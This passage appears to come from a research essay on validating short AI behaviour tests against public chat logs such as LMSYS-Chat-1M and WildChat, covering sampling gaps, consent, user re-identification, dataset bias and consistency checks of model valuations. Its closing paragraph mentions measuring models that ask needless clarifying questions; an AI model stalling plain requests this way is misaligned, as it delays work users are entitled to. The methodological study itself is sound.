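LMSYS-Chat-1M is the most useful for comparing models, because it contains real replies from so many of them. Some, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, are open models, so a researcher could still give them a short test and compare the results with the logs. But the conversations are unevenly divided between models. More than 490,000 are with one version of Vicuna, the site's default, and only 2,241 are with Claude 2. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, there is a 45% chance that the Claude 2 logs contain no cases of it. The fields that Zheng and colleagues list include no user identifier, so the researcher cannot correct for repeat users. The site sometimes assigned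 models at random, and using only those conversations would prevent differences between users from distorting the comparison, but the listed fields don't show which conversations they are.

Developers have much better logs but rarely share them, though they sometimes publish summaries. Anthropic has done this with Clio, a privacy-preserving system for studying how people use its models, and with *Values in the Wild*, a study of the values Claude expresses in conversations. A summary can validate a short test only if it gives the rate of the same behaviour, with the same definition, for each model. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) argues that much of what companies release about usage is high-level and that there is reason to doubt it. As a possible compromise, an outside researcher could register the test scores and the grader's instructions, and the developer could then run the grader on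 its own logs and publish only the counts.

#### Consent

The collections differ in what their users agreed to. WildChat's users had to accept and then confirm a data-sharing agreement before they could chat. The LMSYS site relied on its terms of use for consent. ShareChat's users chose to make their conversations public, which doesn't mean they agreed to take part in research.

Consent to use private logs often comes from a setting that users may never have looked at. Consumer chatbots generally have data sharing on by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which relays a report by 404 Media. ChatGPT has it off by default for business and education customers, so logs from people who allow sharing will contain relatively little office work.

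Removing names from conversation logs doesn't make the users anonymous. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, collected 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 WildChat users and trained a classifier on most of the messages. Given a new message from one of these users, the classifier identified the right user 64% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Rewriting the messages lowered this to 43%, but it would also remove the original wording, which a realistic test needs. A researcher who groups conversations by user to correct the margin of error should keep those groups private.

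#### Selection

None of the public collections is a random sample of AI users. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most LMSYS users were hobbyists and researchers. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. A test might predict these conversations well because they resemble tests.

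Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M with conversations from random users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. WildChat's users as a whole most closely resembled Copilot's most active ones. Later WildChat data also contains large numbers of messages, probably from automated programs, that use identical templates for tasks such as translation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used a filter for repeated phrases that cut about a million English conversations to 247,830. The public version of WildChat-4.8M also leaves out 1.54 million conversations labelled toxic, so it is poorly suited to measuring how often a model produces such content.

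Reweighting logged conversations to match a product's topics may not be enough to make them representative of its use. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the users' messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When they matched pairs of datasets on topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length, accuracy at telling the two apart fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The users' messages therefore differed in ways those categories missed. They also trained models to imitate the users in each dataset, and the measured gaps between assistants changed depending on which imitation the assistants talked to.

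It is therefore better to check a short test against at least two collections of conversation logs. If the results disagree, the cause may be hard to identify. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that comparing ShareChat with WildChat-4.8M mixes differences in how the data was collected, where the users lived and which models they talked to.

#### Ageing

The way people use chatbots changes over time, as the models do. Šekrst and Karlić found that between 2023 and 2025, people became less likely to name the action they wanted and more likely to leave it implied, a shift of 14.9 percentage points. Purely social messages, such as greetings and thanks, fell from 2.3% to 1.6%. A short test built from explicit, polite requests would therefore have matched the 2023 messages better than the 2025 ones. These figures come from conversations that people chose to share, and the kind they share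 may also have changed.

A researcher can give old messages to a new model and study its replies, but this measures how the model would treat past users. Developers may also have trained the new model on the public logs, since researchers already use WildChat for training. Private logs from the last few months avoid most of these problems, if the researcher can get them.

### Validity tests without logs

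Economists have long used stated-preference surveys to ask people whether they would pay for something that has no market price, such as cleaner rivers. They can't check the answers against a true value, so they test whether the answers change as economic theory predicts. In October 2026, Alexander and Kling proposed testing language models the same way.

The researchers adapted a published survey about water quality and asked each model to advise a household on whether to vote for a clean-up that would raise its taxes. The scenarios combined three levels of improvement with three regions. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year and household income from $35,000 to $200,000. The researchers collected ten votes for every combination, 16,200 in all. They ran the study in two rounds and recorded their predictions for the second round's income and region tests before that round began.

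In theory, fewer people should vote in favour as the tax rises, a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it includes, and richer households should be willing to pay at least as much as poorer ones.

At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at the highest tax. At a tax of $3,000, GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87% of the time, while the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did so 0% and 8% of the time. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave a clean-up of the whole region a lower value than a clean-up of the local area inside it, though only one of these reversals was statistically significant in a second analysis. No model's valuation fell as income rose.

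Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the options, so the weak models' constant "yes" may be a response bias. When they asked Haiku for the highest tax it would accept instead of a vote, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650 a year, which contradicts its votes for a $3,000 tax. Many comparisons also passed by default, because a model that would accept any tax up to the $3,000 limit reveals no maximum.

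Passing the theoretical tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but they can still be wrong. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every test that the researchers could score, yet their valuations were about four and six times the averages from the human survey. A model could also pass by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income. Alexander and Kling did not assess criterion validity, which in these surveys means whether stated values match real payments, because a model never pays the tax. They regard whether a model does what it says as a question for tests of agents.

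The approach should work for any short test where some factor ought to change the answer. In a test for needless confirmation, that factor is missing information. "Convert 12 miles to kilometres" needs no clarifying question, "Convert 12 miles" might need one, and "Convert 12" certainly does. The share of replies that ask for clarification should rise across these three requests, but stay about the same when the tester rewords each request without changing what is missing. If a model asks equally often for all three, its score reflects a fixed habit, and there is little point in searching for logs to compare it with.
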